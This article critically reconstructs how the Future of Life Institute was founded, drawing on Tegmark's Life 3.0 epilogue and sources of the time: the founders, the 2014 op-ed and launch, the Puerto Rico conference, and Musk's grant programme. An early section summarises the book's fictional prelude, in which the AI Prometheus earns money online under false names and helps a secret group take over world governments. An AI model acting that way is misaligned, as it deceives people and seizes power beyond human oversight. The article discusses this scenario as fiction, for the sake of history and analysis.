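# Max Tegmark's "The Tale of the FLI Team" and the founding of the Future of Life Institute

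## The book, its epilogue and the five founders

"The Tale of the FLI Team" is the epilogue of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. The other founders were Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; the programmer Jaan Tallinn; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a graduate student at Harvard. The story then covers a private conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and the $10 million that the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged that month for AI safety research. It ends two years later, just after a second conference, at Asilomar in California.

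Much of this happens in private, at dinners, on the phone and in a hotel room. Tegmark's account is the only evidence for most of these scenes, so it matters what sort of text the epilogue is and who the people in it were.

### The terms

AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Tegmark's glossary defines it as general intelligence far beyond human level, and defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Tegmark's first chapter mentions an example of such damage that would leave people alive, a global surveillance state so powerful that nobody could ever topple it.

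The worry that connects these terms is about competence, not malice. A superintelligence would by definition be very good at reaching its goals, whatever they were, so people would need to make sure beforehand that its goals matched their own. Tegmark compares it to someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without hating ants. For people who think the danger is remote, he adds that a modest sum for safety research makes sense even if the risk is merely non-negligible, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This second argument is useful for a new organisation because sceptics need to concede very little to accept it. But it is weaker than it sounds, because an insurer pays out after a fire, while nobody in 2014 could be sure that safety research would work.

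### One book, two tales

*Life 3.0* has a prelude, eight chapters and the epilogue. The title comes from a scheme in which bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn, and so rewrite much of their own "software". Life 3.0, which does not yet exist on Earth, could redesign its hardware too. The chapters run from the nature of intelligence through jobs, weapons and law to scenarios thousands and then billions of years off, and finish with goals and consciousness. Tegmark uses the epilogue to explore what people can do now to get the future they want. It may have started out as a ninth chapter, since its figure numbers begin with 9 and the summary of chapter 1 refers to "chapters 7 through 9".

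The prelude, "The Tale of the Omega Team", is a fictional story about the Omegas, a secret group inside a technology company. They have built an AI called Prometheus that is mediocre at many things but exceptional at programming AI systems. On a Friday morning they set it to redesign itself, and by early afternoon it has far surpassed them. The story draws on the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician Irving J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs a better one still, and the process repeats. Prometheus earns the Omegas up to a million dollars a day doing small online tasks under false names, then far more from animated films, and new technologies follow. Eventually a charity front, the Humanitarian Alliance, takes over the work of national governments, and the Omegas run the planet. They keep Prometheus off the internet throughout,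 and in the prelude it does not escape. Nautilus magazine published the story separately from the book, as an excerpt titled *The Last Invention of Man*.

The book opens with an invented "tale" of a "team", the Omegas, and closes with a true one about the FLI team. The prelude ends with the promise of "another tale", but that tale is humanity's own future with AI, which nobody has written yet. The epilogue never mentions the Omegas, though it is hard not to compare the two groups. Both are small and idealistic, and both believe that the future depends on AI. The Omegas build an AI and deceive everyone about it, while FLI's founders build nothing themselves and spend their time persuading the people who do.

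Between the two tales, Tegmark makes his own position clear. In chapter 1, he sorts opinion about advanced AI into three camps. Digital utopians, such as Google's co-founder Larry Page, expect it fairly soon and welcome it. Techno-skeptics, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think it is so distant that worrying now is a distraction. Members of the "beneficial-AI movement", which includes FLI, think it may well come this century and that a good outcome will take work. The chapter also gives a first, brief account of FLI's founding and the Puerto Rico conference. This account covers mostly public events, and the more personal details, such as the tears, the sushi and the dropped phone calls, appear in the epilogue.

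### A memoir by the head of the organisation

In the epilogue, Tegmark describes writing it in a window seat on a flight from San Francisco to Boston on 9 January 2017, on his way home from the Asilomar conference, with Chita-Tegmark asleep beside him. He writes in the present tense, as if in a diary, but he must have revised the text between that day and the book's publication in August, because he later reports that more than a thousand AI researchers have signed the principles agreed at Asilomar since FLI posted them online, and that volunteers have translated them into several languages.

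The events of 2014 were by then two to three years old, recent enough for a participant to remember the main lines well but distant enough for dates and dialogue to shift. Dates have also shifted in retellings. The epilogue traces FLI to a New Year's resolution for 2014, but 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, a podcast page, dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, months after FLI's launch and only days before the conference it supposedly inspired.

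As narrator, Tegmark also had a stake in the story. His short essay for the website Edge, *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), already described the work of the "newly formed" institute, and Edge lists him as its president. He dedicates *Life 3.0* to the FLI team, says openly that he tells the story to explain why he has become more optimistic, and ends by urging readers to act. A story with that purpose needs a gloomy beginning followed by a run of successes. All this gives Tegmark a reason to choose scenes that fit and pass over meetings that led to nothing, though it doesn't make the epilogue false.

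In the acknowledgments, Tegmark thanks Chita-Tegmark and Aguirre for commenting on drafts of the entire book, and Tallinn for feedback on parts of it. Two of the people best placed to spot a mistake therefore read the epilogue before publication, which makes gross invention unlikely. He names neither Krakovna nor Musk among these readers. The readers who were there shared Tegmark's interest in FLI's good name, and they still do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, the five founders make up its entire board today, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

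The epilogue is most reliable where it describes something public, such as an op-ed, an open letter, a tweet or a launch event, because anyone can check its account against the record. There is no such record of what Musk said on a bad line to Uruguay or how Tegmark felt in a London pedestrian tunnel.

### Who already worked on AI risk

When FLI was founded, three other organizations were already working in its field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It did technical research on how to build an advanced AI with goals friendly to people. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opened in 2005 and had a broader scope, covering the large questions about humanity's prospects. A reporter who visited it for The New Republic's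 *Apocalypse Soon* found a handful of men at whiteboards full of algebra, arguing over whether superintelligent computers could wipe out the human race. Tallinn had helped to found the third organization, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge.

Tegmark calls these three FLI's "sister organizations", but he writes that most of the earlier work was done by a few independent thinkers, naming Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Michael Vassar. Because they were not professional AI researchers, the people building AI systems mostly ignored them. Some researchers who shared their concern kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. He says FLI set out to change this by "mainstreaming" AI safety, making it a normal topic among AI researchers. His account is flattering to FLI, but it also credits the older groups with the ideas, which FLI adopted largely unchanged.

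A standing note on FLI's website, printed for instance under *From the New Yorker Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia* (2015), describes FLI as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. MIRI is fourteen years older and still exists, so FLI can be the oldest only if the definition of "think tank" excludes MIRI.

### The founders in early 2014

Tegmark, the centre of the group, was a cosmologist who had taken a degree in economics in Stockholm before turning to physics. SCAI's *Max Tegmark*, a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, then Munich, Princeton, the University of Pennsylvania and, from September 2004, MIT. He says he had worried since he was fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race, that technology was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. In January 2014 he was touring with his first book, *Our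 Mathematical Universe*, which was nearly all physics but had one chapter on that worry.

Chita-Tegmark was a graduate student. WISE's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a profile from an education organisation in Qatar, lists a master's degree in education from Harvard and a doctorate in developmental psychology from Boston University. In the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a page of questions and answers, she credits her husband with getting her interested in intelligence and activism, which supports his picture of a project that began at home. She also recalls, though he does not mention it, that she was the only founder with a background in social science, and that it took her a while to see this as a useful perspective rather than an impediment.

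Aguirre, a theoretical cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was an old friend of the couple. He and Tegmark had already worked together on the Foundational Questions Institute, a nonprofit that funds physics research. Tegmark wrote in 2017 that the two had been running it, including its grant competitions, for over a decade. So before FLI existed, two of its founders knew how to incorporate a charity, judge research proposals and distribute donors' money. Of everything in the founders' backgrounds, this experience probably had the most influence on what FLI could do quickly once Musk's money came.

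Tallinn brought money and contacts. He is an Estonian programmer who worked on the file-sharing service Kazaa and then on Skype. Chapter 1 of *Life 3.0* calls him "Skype founder", but the epilogue's description, that he helped create the software, is safer. He was the only one of the five who had already started an organisation devoted to existential risk, CSER. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (31 May 2014) names him as CSER's founder and as one of FLI's "five founding members", which confirms the number in a document from the time. Tegmark calls Tallinn a friend and was also an adviser to CSER. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, CSER's notice of an op-ed on AI that Tegmark co-wrote that spring, lists Tegmark among the centre's advisers.

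Krakovna is the founder whose route to FLI owed least to Tegmark. She was at Harvard, working on a doctorate in statistics and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Tegmark's epilogue mentions her silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the Future of Life Institute's board profile, *Victoria Krakovna*, confirms. It also mentions the Citadel, a shared house for a dozen or so young idealists that she had started in the Boston area the summer before. Tegmark says he and his wife wanted someone to lead a team of young volunteers and that she was the "logical choice", but he doesn't say how they knew her. In an interview page on the institute's site, also titled *Victoria Krakovna*, she says that as a graduate student she joined the "rationality community", a network of people who try to reason more carefully and who meet online and in local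 groups. There she became convinced that the long-term future and AI safety were important, which led her to FLI. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but in hers she was already convinced before she was invited. She was also part of a circle that had been discussing Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's ideas for years, so the older organisations' thinking reached FLI through her as well as through Tallinn.

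None of the five founders was an established AI researcher. Krakovna came closest, but she was still a student. Tegmark's complaint about the earlier thinkers therefore applied to his own team, as he acknowledges in chapter 1 when he writes that leading researchers would be hard to draw to a conference "organized by outsiders they didn't know". The founders needed an insider to attract these researchers, and they found Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, whom Tegmark first met in person in June 2014.

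## From a New Year's resolution to a launch at MIT, January to May 2014

Tegmark's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. He writes that he kept it during his book tour that January, when he and Chita-Tegmark brainstormed a lot about a nonprofit that would help people manage technology wisely. She insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Bostrom's group in Oxford was already called the Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark also liked because it was more inclusive.

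The plan may have been less definite in January than this suggests. Krakovna announced FLI on a forum of the rationality community, in a post dated 14 June 2014 on GreaterWrong, a site for reading the forum. Someone who had apparently met the couple at MIRI during the same tour replied to the post, recalling that Tegmark had said he was thinking of giving more of his time to existential risk and had asked how he could help. He sounds as if he was still looking for a role, though he could have been asking this everywhere while planning his own organisation.

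### Santa Cruz and London

On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where the couple had dinner with Aguirre as the sun set over the Pacific and persuaded him to join them. An SF Station event listing puts Tegmark's talk on *Our Mathematical Universe* at Bookshop Santa Cruz that same Wednesday, so the date and place are sound. The claim that they persuaded Aguirre there rests on Tegmark's word, though Aguirre read the scene in draft and could have corrected it.

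The following week Tegmark was in London, where the Royal Institution filmed him giving a talk on 30 January. He had contacted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and Hassabis invited him to its headquarters. Hassabis had visited Tegmark at MIT two years earlier, and Tegmark was amazed at how much DeepMind had grown since. Seeing a vast office full of people trying to "solve intelligence", in Hassabis's words, gave him a gut feeling that they might succeed.

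The next evening Tegmark explained the idea to Tallinn over Skype. Within an hour, by Tegmark's account, Tallinn had agreed to fund FLI with up to $100,000 a year. A year later, after the Puerto Rico conference, Tallinn joked that it was the best investment he had ever made. In her announcement, Krakovna thanked Tallinn for seed funding but didn't name a sum. She also thanked a second donor, Matt Wage, whom Tegmark doesn't mention in his account of the founding. FLI could do a lot with little money at this stage because volunteers did all the work.

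Tegmark had a gap in the schedule his publisher had arranged for the day after the call, so he went to the Science Museum. There he saw Stephenson's Rocket, a Model T Ford, a replica of the Apollo 11 lander, computers from Babbage's onwards, and an exhibit on the mind that ran from experiments on frogs' legs to brain scans. He cried on his way out, in the crowded pedestrian tunnel to South Kensington station.

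Tegmark explains the thought behind his tears. People first built machines that reproduced natural forces such as wind, lightning and the strength of horses. Then they realised that their own bodies were machines, and the discovery of nerve cells began to blur the line between body and mind. Now they were building machines that could outperform minds too. He asks whether, in discovering what they were, people were inevitably making themselves obsolete. His reasoning doesn't show that this is inevitable. If minds are physical systems, machines may be able to match them, but that doesn't determine what people then do with such machines. Tegmark had to leave the question open, because answering yes would have made FLI pointless.

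### The sushi dinner and the year before it

Five days later he and Chita-Tegmark invited Krakovna to their home and told her their idea. Tegmark writes that "FLI had been born" before they finished the sushi. Aguirre and Tallinn had already agreed, one over dinner and the other over Skype.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, recounts in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017) that Krakovna first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the Citadel, her shared house, in the autumn of 2013. Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had attended a CFAR workshop that March, and the two men had worked with Aguirre on a Foundational Questions Institute conference in 2011. According to CFAR, by 2013 all four wanted to do more about existential risk, and meeting the young people around the Citadel helped them form the idea of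 an organisation in which volunteers would contribute ideas and carry them out.

The two versions are compatible, since a person can have a vague wish one year and act on it the next. But the epilogue credits FLI's founding to Tegmark's resolution, his wife's good sense and their friends' trust, while CFAR's version also credits a whole community that had done preparatory work. Tegmark himself supplied a quotation supporting CFAR's version: "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". CFAR published it in January 2017, the same month he was writing the epilogue, where CFAR has no part in the founding scenes.

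CFAR compiled the case studies to show what its workshops had achieved, and it asked people to guess how things would have gone without them. Krakovna guessed that, without the rationality community, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did and the Puerto Rico conference might never have happened, though some of the founders would most likely have started a similar project anyway. Such guesses can't measure CFAR's influence. The details of who attended which workshop and who met whom are more reliable, and they show that the group had begun to form before the New Year's resolution.

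CSER has also claimed some credit for FLI. In a 2021 submission to the REF, the exercise that grades research at British universities, it listed FLI among the new centres it had influenced, and wrote that such centres consulted its team while they were setting up. It almost certainly had some influence, because Tallinn had co-founded CSER and Tegmark advised it. But the REF rewards universities for showing this sort of influence, which gave CSER an incentive to claim it.

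### February, March or May?

Tegmark gives no date for the sushi dinner, but the intervals he gives narrow it to within a few days. The London week began on Monday 27 January. The Skype call came a day after the visit to DeepMind, the museum a day after the call, and the dinner five days after the museum. The dinner was therefore a week after the DeepMind visit, on 3 February if he went on the Monday or 7 February if he went on the Friday. The filmed talk on 30 January doesn't narrow the range further.

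Encyclopedias and CFAR give March 2014 instead. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* does too, but its entry relies on an encyclopedia article that cites CFAR, so the agreement is weak evidence. The date most likely comes from a meeting on 15 March, when about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area came to the Tegmarks' house to brainstorm. Tegmark calls this "our first meeting" in chapter 1 of his book. It took place five or six weeks after the dinner, and was followed by regular sessions at the house, where the ideas that people rated highest became projects.

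The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates both the founding and the launch to May 2014, and Krakovna gave the same month in her announcement. FLI became a legal body that month. A photograph in the epilogue, dated 23 May in its caption, shows all five founders celebrating the incorporation, again with sushi, though the paperwork may have gone through some days earlier. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in a database of American nonprofits, start in 2014, which confirms the year. The public launch was on 24 May.

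The founders agreed to work together in early February, held their first wider meeting in mid-March and had a registered organisation by late May. May is the best single date for the institution's founding, because before then FLI was an informal group of friends with a name.

### The op-ed

FLI was already using that name in print. The guests on 15 March broadly agreed that they should pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but that their first big goal should be making AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and one of Tegmark's physics colleagues at MIT, suggested starting with an op-ed. Tegmark recruited Stuart Russell, whom he had not yet met, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The piece went through many edits, but The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned it down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog.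 Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at the top of the front page.

The Huffington Post ran the op-ed on 19 April 2014 as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", five weeks after Wilczek's suggestion. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran it on 1 May. Both dates come from *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, a Singularity Weblog article on a dispute that the op-ed set off.

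The four authors opened with a new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They described autonomous weapons as a near-term risk and economic upheaval as a medium-term one. Looking further ahead, they pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than they do in a human brain, and they repeated Good's argument that highly intelligent machines could keep improving their own design. They argued that the short-term effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effect on whether it could be controlled at all.

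The authors then made the comparison that people remembered. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was "more or less what is happening with AI". The comparison assumes that superintelligence would also arrive within decades, which techno-skeptics disputed. The argument from physics shows that such machines are possible, but not when anyone will build them. However, the authors asked only that people think about what they could do now to improve the odds, and a serious possibility is enough to justify that.

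According to the op-ed, little serious research on these questions was going on outside nonprofits such as CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had not yet celebrated its incorporation. The Independent ran the piece under Hawking's name as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. The authors' biographies there did not mention that Tegmark had founded FLI, or that he, Russell and Hawking were all advisers to CSER. In its own notice of the piece, CSER presented the op-ed as the work of its advisers together with Wilczek, and did not mention FLI.

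In chapter 1, Tegmark writes that the Huffington Post's front page "triggered a wave of media coverage" that lasted for the rest of the year. In the epilogue he says more cautiously that the op-ed "helped ignite the public debate". The cautious wording is better, since the Independent put Hawking's name in its headline, a major film was in cinemas, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that autumn. Tegmark mentions the book but not the Independent, which probably did much to make the public associate the warning with Hawking. Wilczek, who had the idea, got much less attention.

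### The launch

The launch is the best-documented event of these months, with a video, a transcript and photographs on its web page. It was held at 7 p.m. on Saturday 24 May in MIT's auditorium 10-250 (Tegmark 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The actor Alan Alda, who had also presented science on television, chaired a panel on "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". The geneticist George Church spoke on synthetic biology and his Harvard colleague Ting Wu on personal genetics. Andrew McAfee of MIT discussed the economic effects of new machines, Wilczek near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn long-term AI.

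The programme was broader than readers of *Life 3.0* would expect from an organisation that had chosen AI safety as its first goal. Two of the five speakers were there to cover genetics and biology. CSER reported a week later that the discussion had ranged over personal genetics, AI and how scientists can argue for safe technology. It also printed FLI's mission statement, which refers to "safeguarding life" and "optimistic visions of the future" but not to AI. Chita-Tegmark's wish for a positive tone had evidently influenced the founding documents.

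Krakovna's announcement three weeks later is the closest thing to a second founder's account from the time, and it is more practical than Tegmark's. She described a volunteer-run hub on the American East Coast where people who cared about existential risk would meet to brainstorm. Projects in preparation included improving Wikipedia articles on existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines. Tegmark had assembled an advisory board that included Russell, Church, Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman, one of the stars of *Transcendence*. When readers asked why Freeman was on the board, Krakovna answered that he could advise on science outreach and that Tegmark already had connections with both him and Alda.

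Other readers asked why the field needed a fourth organisation. Krakovna replied that MIRI was concentrating on technical research, and that FLI was close to Harvard and MIT and would do more outreach and less research than the groups in Oxford and Cambridge. One reader, not satisfied, asked who would question the older groups' conclusions if FLI only promoted them. This reader thought that four organisations with such close ties ought to debate one another, and that FLI should be willing to work with intelligent people who disagreed with MIRI. Krakovna asked what they would be expected to disagree about. She told another reader that FLI was young, did not want to narrow its scope too early, and might do some strategic research of its own.

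## The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million

After the launch, the founders spent the rest of 2014 preparing a conference for leading AI researchers. They wanted to move the discussion of AI safety "from worrying to working", in Tegmark's phrase, by having researchers stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start right away. This goal suited a divided field, because techno-skeptics and people who expected superintelligence within decades could both see the point of studying how to make AI systems do what people want.

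FLI prepared a document on research priorities for the participants to discuss. The team collected ideas from around the world and asked for comments on the growing list. Stuart Russell and several volunteers, chiefly Daniel Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah, then condensed it. Tegmark phoned many AI researchers because he needed enough of them to attract the rest. The founders' highest hope was that the document might persuade somebody to pay for the research, since government agencies were funding almost none.

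The meeting was small and cheap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), it had 79 participants and three days of talks, and Tallinn paid for all of it. FLI spent about 5% of its $2.9 million for that year, or roughly $145,000, on conferences, most of it in Puerto Rico.

### Musk and the press ban

On 2 August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Tegmark contacted him, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Tegmark was nervous and starstruck, but Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and come to the conference. He also said he might fund a research programme that FLI could announce there.

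They first met in person that October, when Musk came to MIT for a symposium on space. He spoke about space exploration for an hour to more than a thousand students. At the end a student asked about AI, and Musk said in his answer, "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". According to Tegmark, most of the media reported nothing else. He concluded that journalists had an incentive to highlight divisions, while FLI was trying to find common ground. His complaint is only partly fair, because Musk chose those words himself and had compared AI with nuclear weapons two months earlier in a tweet, which no journalist had edited.

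FLI therefore barred journalists from the Puerto Rico conference and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. This probably helped cautious researchers to speak freely. It also means that the main witnesses are participants, who can't say much. Tegmark names the eight people on the panel about superintelligence, including Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but doesn't report what any of them argued.

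Tegmark quotes one other participant, the Cornell professor Bart Selman, who emailed that he had "never seen a better organized or more exciting" scientific meeting. Selman's praise may well be sincere, but he wasn't a neutral observer, because he had sat on the same panel and later won a small FLI grant. Tegmark also chose which email to print.

### From $5 million to $10 million

Musk's support nearly fell through a week before the conference. On 27 December, Tegmark reached him on a bad line to Uruguay, and Musk told him, "I don't think this is gonna work". Musk feared that a safety programme would create a false sense of security, so that reckless researchers could forge ahead while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark argued that the programme would make the topic mainstream and draw more AI researchers into safety work. Then the line dropped. Musk later emailed an offer of $5 million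 over three years and, in the next sentence, wondered whether to make it $10 million.

Only Tegmark has described this call. If his account is accurate, Musk raised a real problem. People who feel protected against a risk may take more of it, which economists call moral hazard. Tegmark's answer doesn't remove the problem, because a developer can point to other people's safety research without using any of it. But reckless developers would presumably have gone ahead without the programme too, and then hardly anyone would have been working on safety.

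FLI gave the public a different account of Musk's motives. In the announcement of 15 January, which the robotics site Robohub reprinted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed with them. He was referring to the 2015 open letter, which called for research on robust and beneficial AI. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, an FLI press release, wrote that seeing this widespread agreement had moved Musk to fund the programme. But according to Tegmark, Musk offered the money two weeks before the letter became public, so the signatures can't explain his offer, though he may have known that support was growing.

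### The announcement

In Puerto Rico, Musk met Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark in their hotel room and approved the detailed plans for the grants. The next day they filmed an interview with him. FLI had scheduled the announcement for 7 p.m. on Sunday 4 January.

Fifteen minutes before the founders were due to leave for the session, Musk's assistant called to say that he might not be able to go through with it. Musk then came by and explained that his rocket company, SpaceX, had a launch in two days and hoped to land a rocket's first stage on a ship for the first time. His team didn't want other news about him to distract from the launch. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want media attention either. They agreed that Musk would announce a gift without naming a sum, to make it less newsworthy, and that Tegmark would use the Chatham House Rule to keep the announcement secret. It would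 stay secret for nine days if the rocket reached the space station, whether or not the landing worked, and longer if the rocket exploded on launch.

Tegmark was moderating the superintelligence panel and had told the panelists to stay in their seats afterwards, without saying why. He then handed Musk the microphone. Musk said he would give a large amount to AI safety research, and the audience applauded loudly. By Tegmark's account, most people in the room wouldn't have known the amount. The rocket later reached orbit, but the landing failed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the $10 million figure on 15 January, eleven days after the session. FLI's annual report lists Musk's announcement of the donation among the conference's three big results.

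### Where the money went

A week after the public announcement, FLI opened an online portal for applications, drawing on Tegmark and Aguirre's experience with physics grants. About 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million ($105 million in the annual report). On 1 July, after two rounds of review, FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

FLI put the first round's total at about $7 million. Some of this came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian funder that the charity evaluator GiveWell had helped to create, although Vanian's (2015) Fortune report, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, treated all of it as part of Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy explained its decision in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI had limited Musk's share of the round to $6 million from the outset, and his terms released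 it at $2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward, because a one-year project would use the first year's money and leave the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy also thought that $6 million would leave promising proposals without funding, so it added $1,186,000.

| Part of the programme | Amount | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge, January 2015 | $10,000,000 | Musk |
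| First round, 2015: limit on Musk's share | $6,000,000 | Musk |
| First round, 2015: extra funds | $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| First round, 2015: sum of the 37 listed awards | $6,704,830 | Both |
| Second round, 2018: sum of the ten listed awards | $2,000,036 | Musk |

The two contributions to the first round come to almost $7.2 million, close to the $7.1 million in the annual report. But the individual awards listed there add up to only $6.7 million, and the Future of Life Institute's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI doesn't explain the differences. It paid most grants in yearly instalments and made the later instalments depend on progress, so the final total could have fallen below the amount first awarded. One winner, the forecasting project AI Impacts, confirmed its $49,310 award in Grace (2015), *New funding for AI Impacts*.

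The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a larger figure of $11 million, which is Musk's full pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant. This is the size of the whole planned programme, not the amount the 37 teams received.

In July 2015 FLI said it would hold back the remaining $4 million for the areas that turned out to be most promising. It awarded half of this three years later. Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that the second round went to ten projects on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and that both rounds were part of Musk's original pledge. The two rounds therefore account for at most $8 million of the $10 million. The other $2 million or more could have paid for workshops, administration or later work, or Musk may never have paid it.

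FLI's tax filings don't settle the matter. The figures ProPublica extracted from them show $10.4 million in contributions from all donors from 2015 to 2018. Open Philanthropy gave FLI more than $1.5 million in that period, counting the general support in Open Philanthropy's own list of grants. Musk and all other donors therefore gave less than $9 million, so he can't have paid the full $10 million into FLI's own accounts by the end of 2018.

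He could have paid it elsewhere, though. FLI made its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account in which a charity holds donated money and pays it out on the donor's advice. Such payments may not appear in FLI's accounts, which could explain why FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015 when its tax return for that year lists expenses of $1.7 million.

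The documents show what FLI awarded, but not how much Musk finally paid. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that the Musk Foundation sent FLI $4 million. That was probably a separate gift, since both grant rounds were years old by then. The "Musk-funded" label critics later gave FLI is mostly accurate, at least for the first round, because he provided more than four-fifths of the money.

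### Did AI safety become mainstream?

In Tegmark's account, AI safety became mainstream in steps, beginning with the Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 open letter. Almost everyone at the conference signed the letter, and Musk tweeted a link to it on 11 January. More than 8,000 people signed, including research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Volunteers in Boston and India worked in shifts to remove signatures such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

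After that, Tegmark argues, nobody could easily say that people concerned about AI safety didn't know what they were talking about. He has a point, but the signatories had agreed to little. The most alarming word in the letter was "pitfalls", and someone could sign it without believing that AI might threaten humanity. Newspapers nevertheless reported it as an attempt to prevent a robot uprising.

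The grants are stronger evidence, because researchers had to commit their time. The winners included Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two of the main associations of AI researchers, and teams at Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. But a good part of the money went to people who were already convinced. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a research centre under Bostrom. That award and the grants to MIRI, CFAR, CFAR's summer programme and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford came to about $2.1 million, nearly a third of the first round. Russell, who had helped write the research priorities and sat on FLI's advisory board, won the largest grant for a single project, $342,727.

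Open Philanthropy is the best available outside judge, but it is not fully independent. FLI's staff reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's reports before publication. Dewey, who had helped run the competition for FLI, had joined Open Philanthropy by the time of the second report, which relied on assessments by him and one other person.

In its first report, Open Philanthropy praised the conference, the review panel and the quality of the applications. It called the competition the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. But it complained that the first stage drew significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. It also objected that FLI had urged finalists to keep their budgets low, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the winners included so little work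 on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme again after the projects had run for a year and a half. By then, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant winners had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy believed that the programme had made safety research seem more legitimate, but was unsure by how much. It judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. These recipients would probably have done similar work without the grants.

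Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. Musk had expressed a similar fear on the phone, but about reckless developers rather than academics looking for grants.

The second report describes one fairly clear case of influence. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected a similar link to a military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence.

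Tegmark's remaining evidence is broader and harder to connect with FLI. Six large companies, including Google and Microsoft, formed a partnership on beneficial AI. Donors gave $10 million or more to each of three new efforts in Cambridge, Pittsburgh and Miami, and others expanded the older organisations. Musk and other entrepreneurs launched OpenAI with a billion-dollar commitment. Tegmark counts OpenAI's launch as a gain for AI safety, although its founders aimed to build advanced AI as well as to make it beneficial.

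All of this came after Puerto Rico, but other things had changed too. Musk had come across Bostrom's book before FLI approached him. AI was also improving fast, which gave researchers and companies a reason to think about safety regardless of what FLI did. Google had already bought DeepMind, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The older organisations had also worked out many of the arguments years before AI researchers began to listen.

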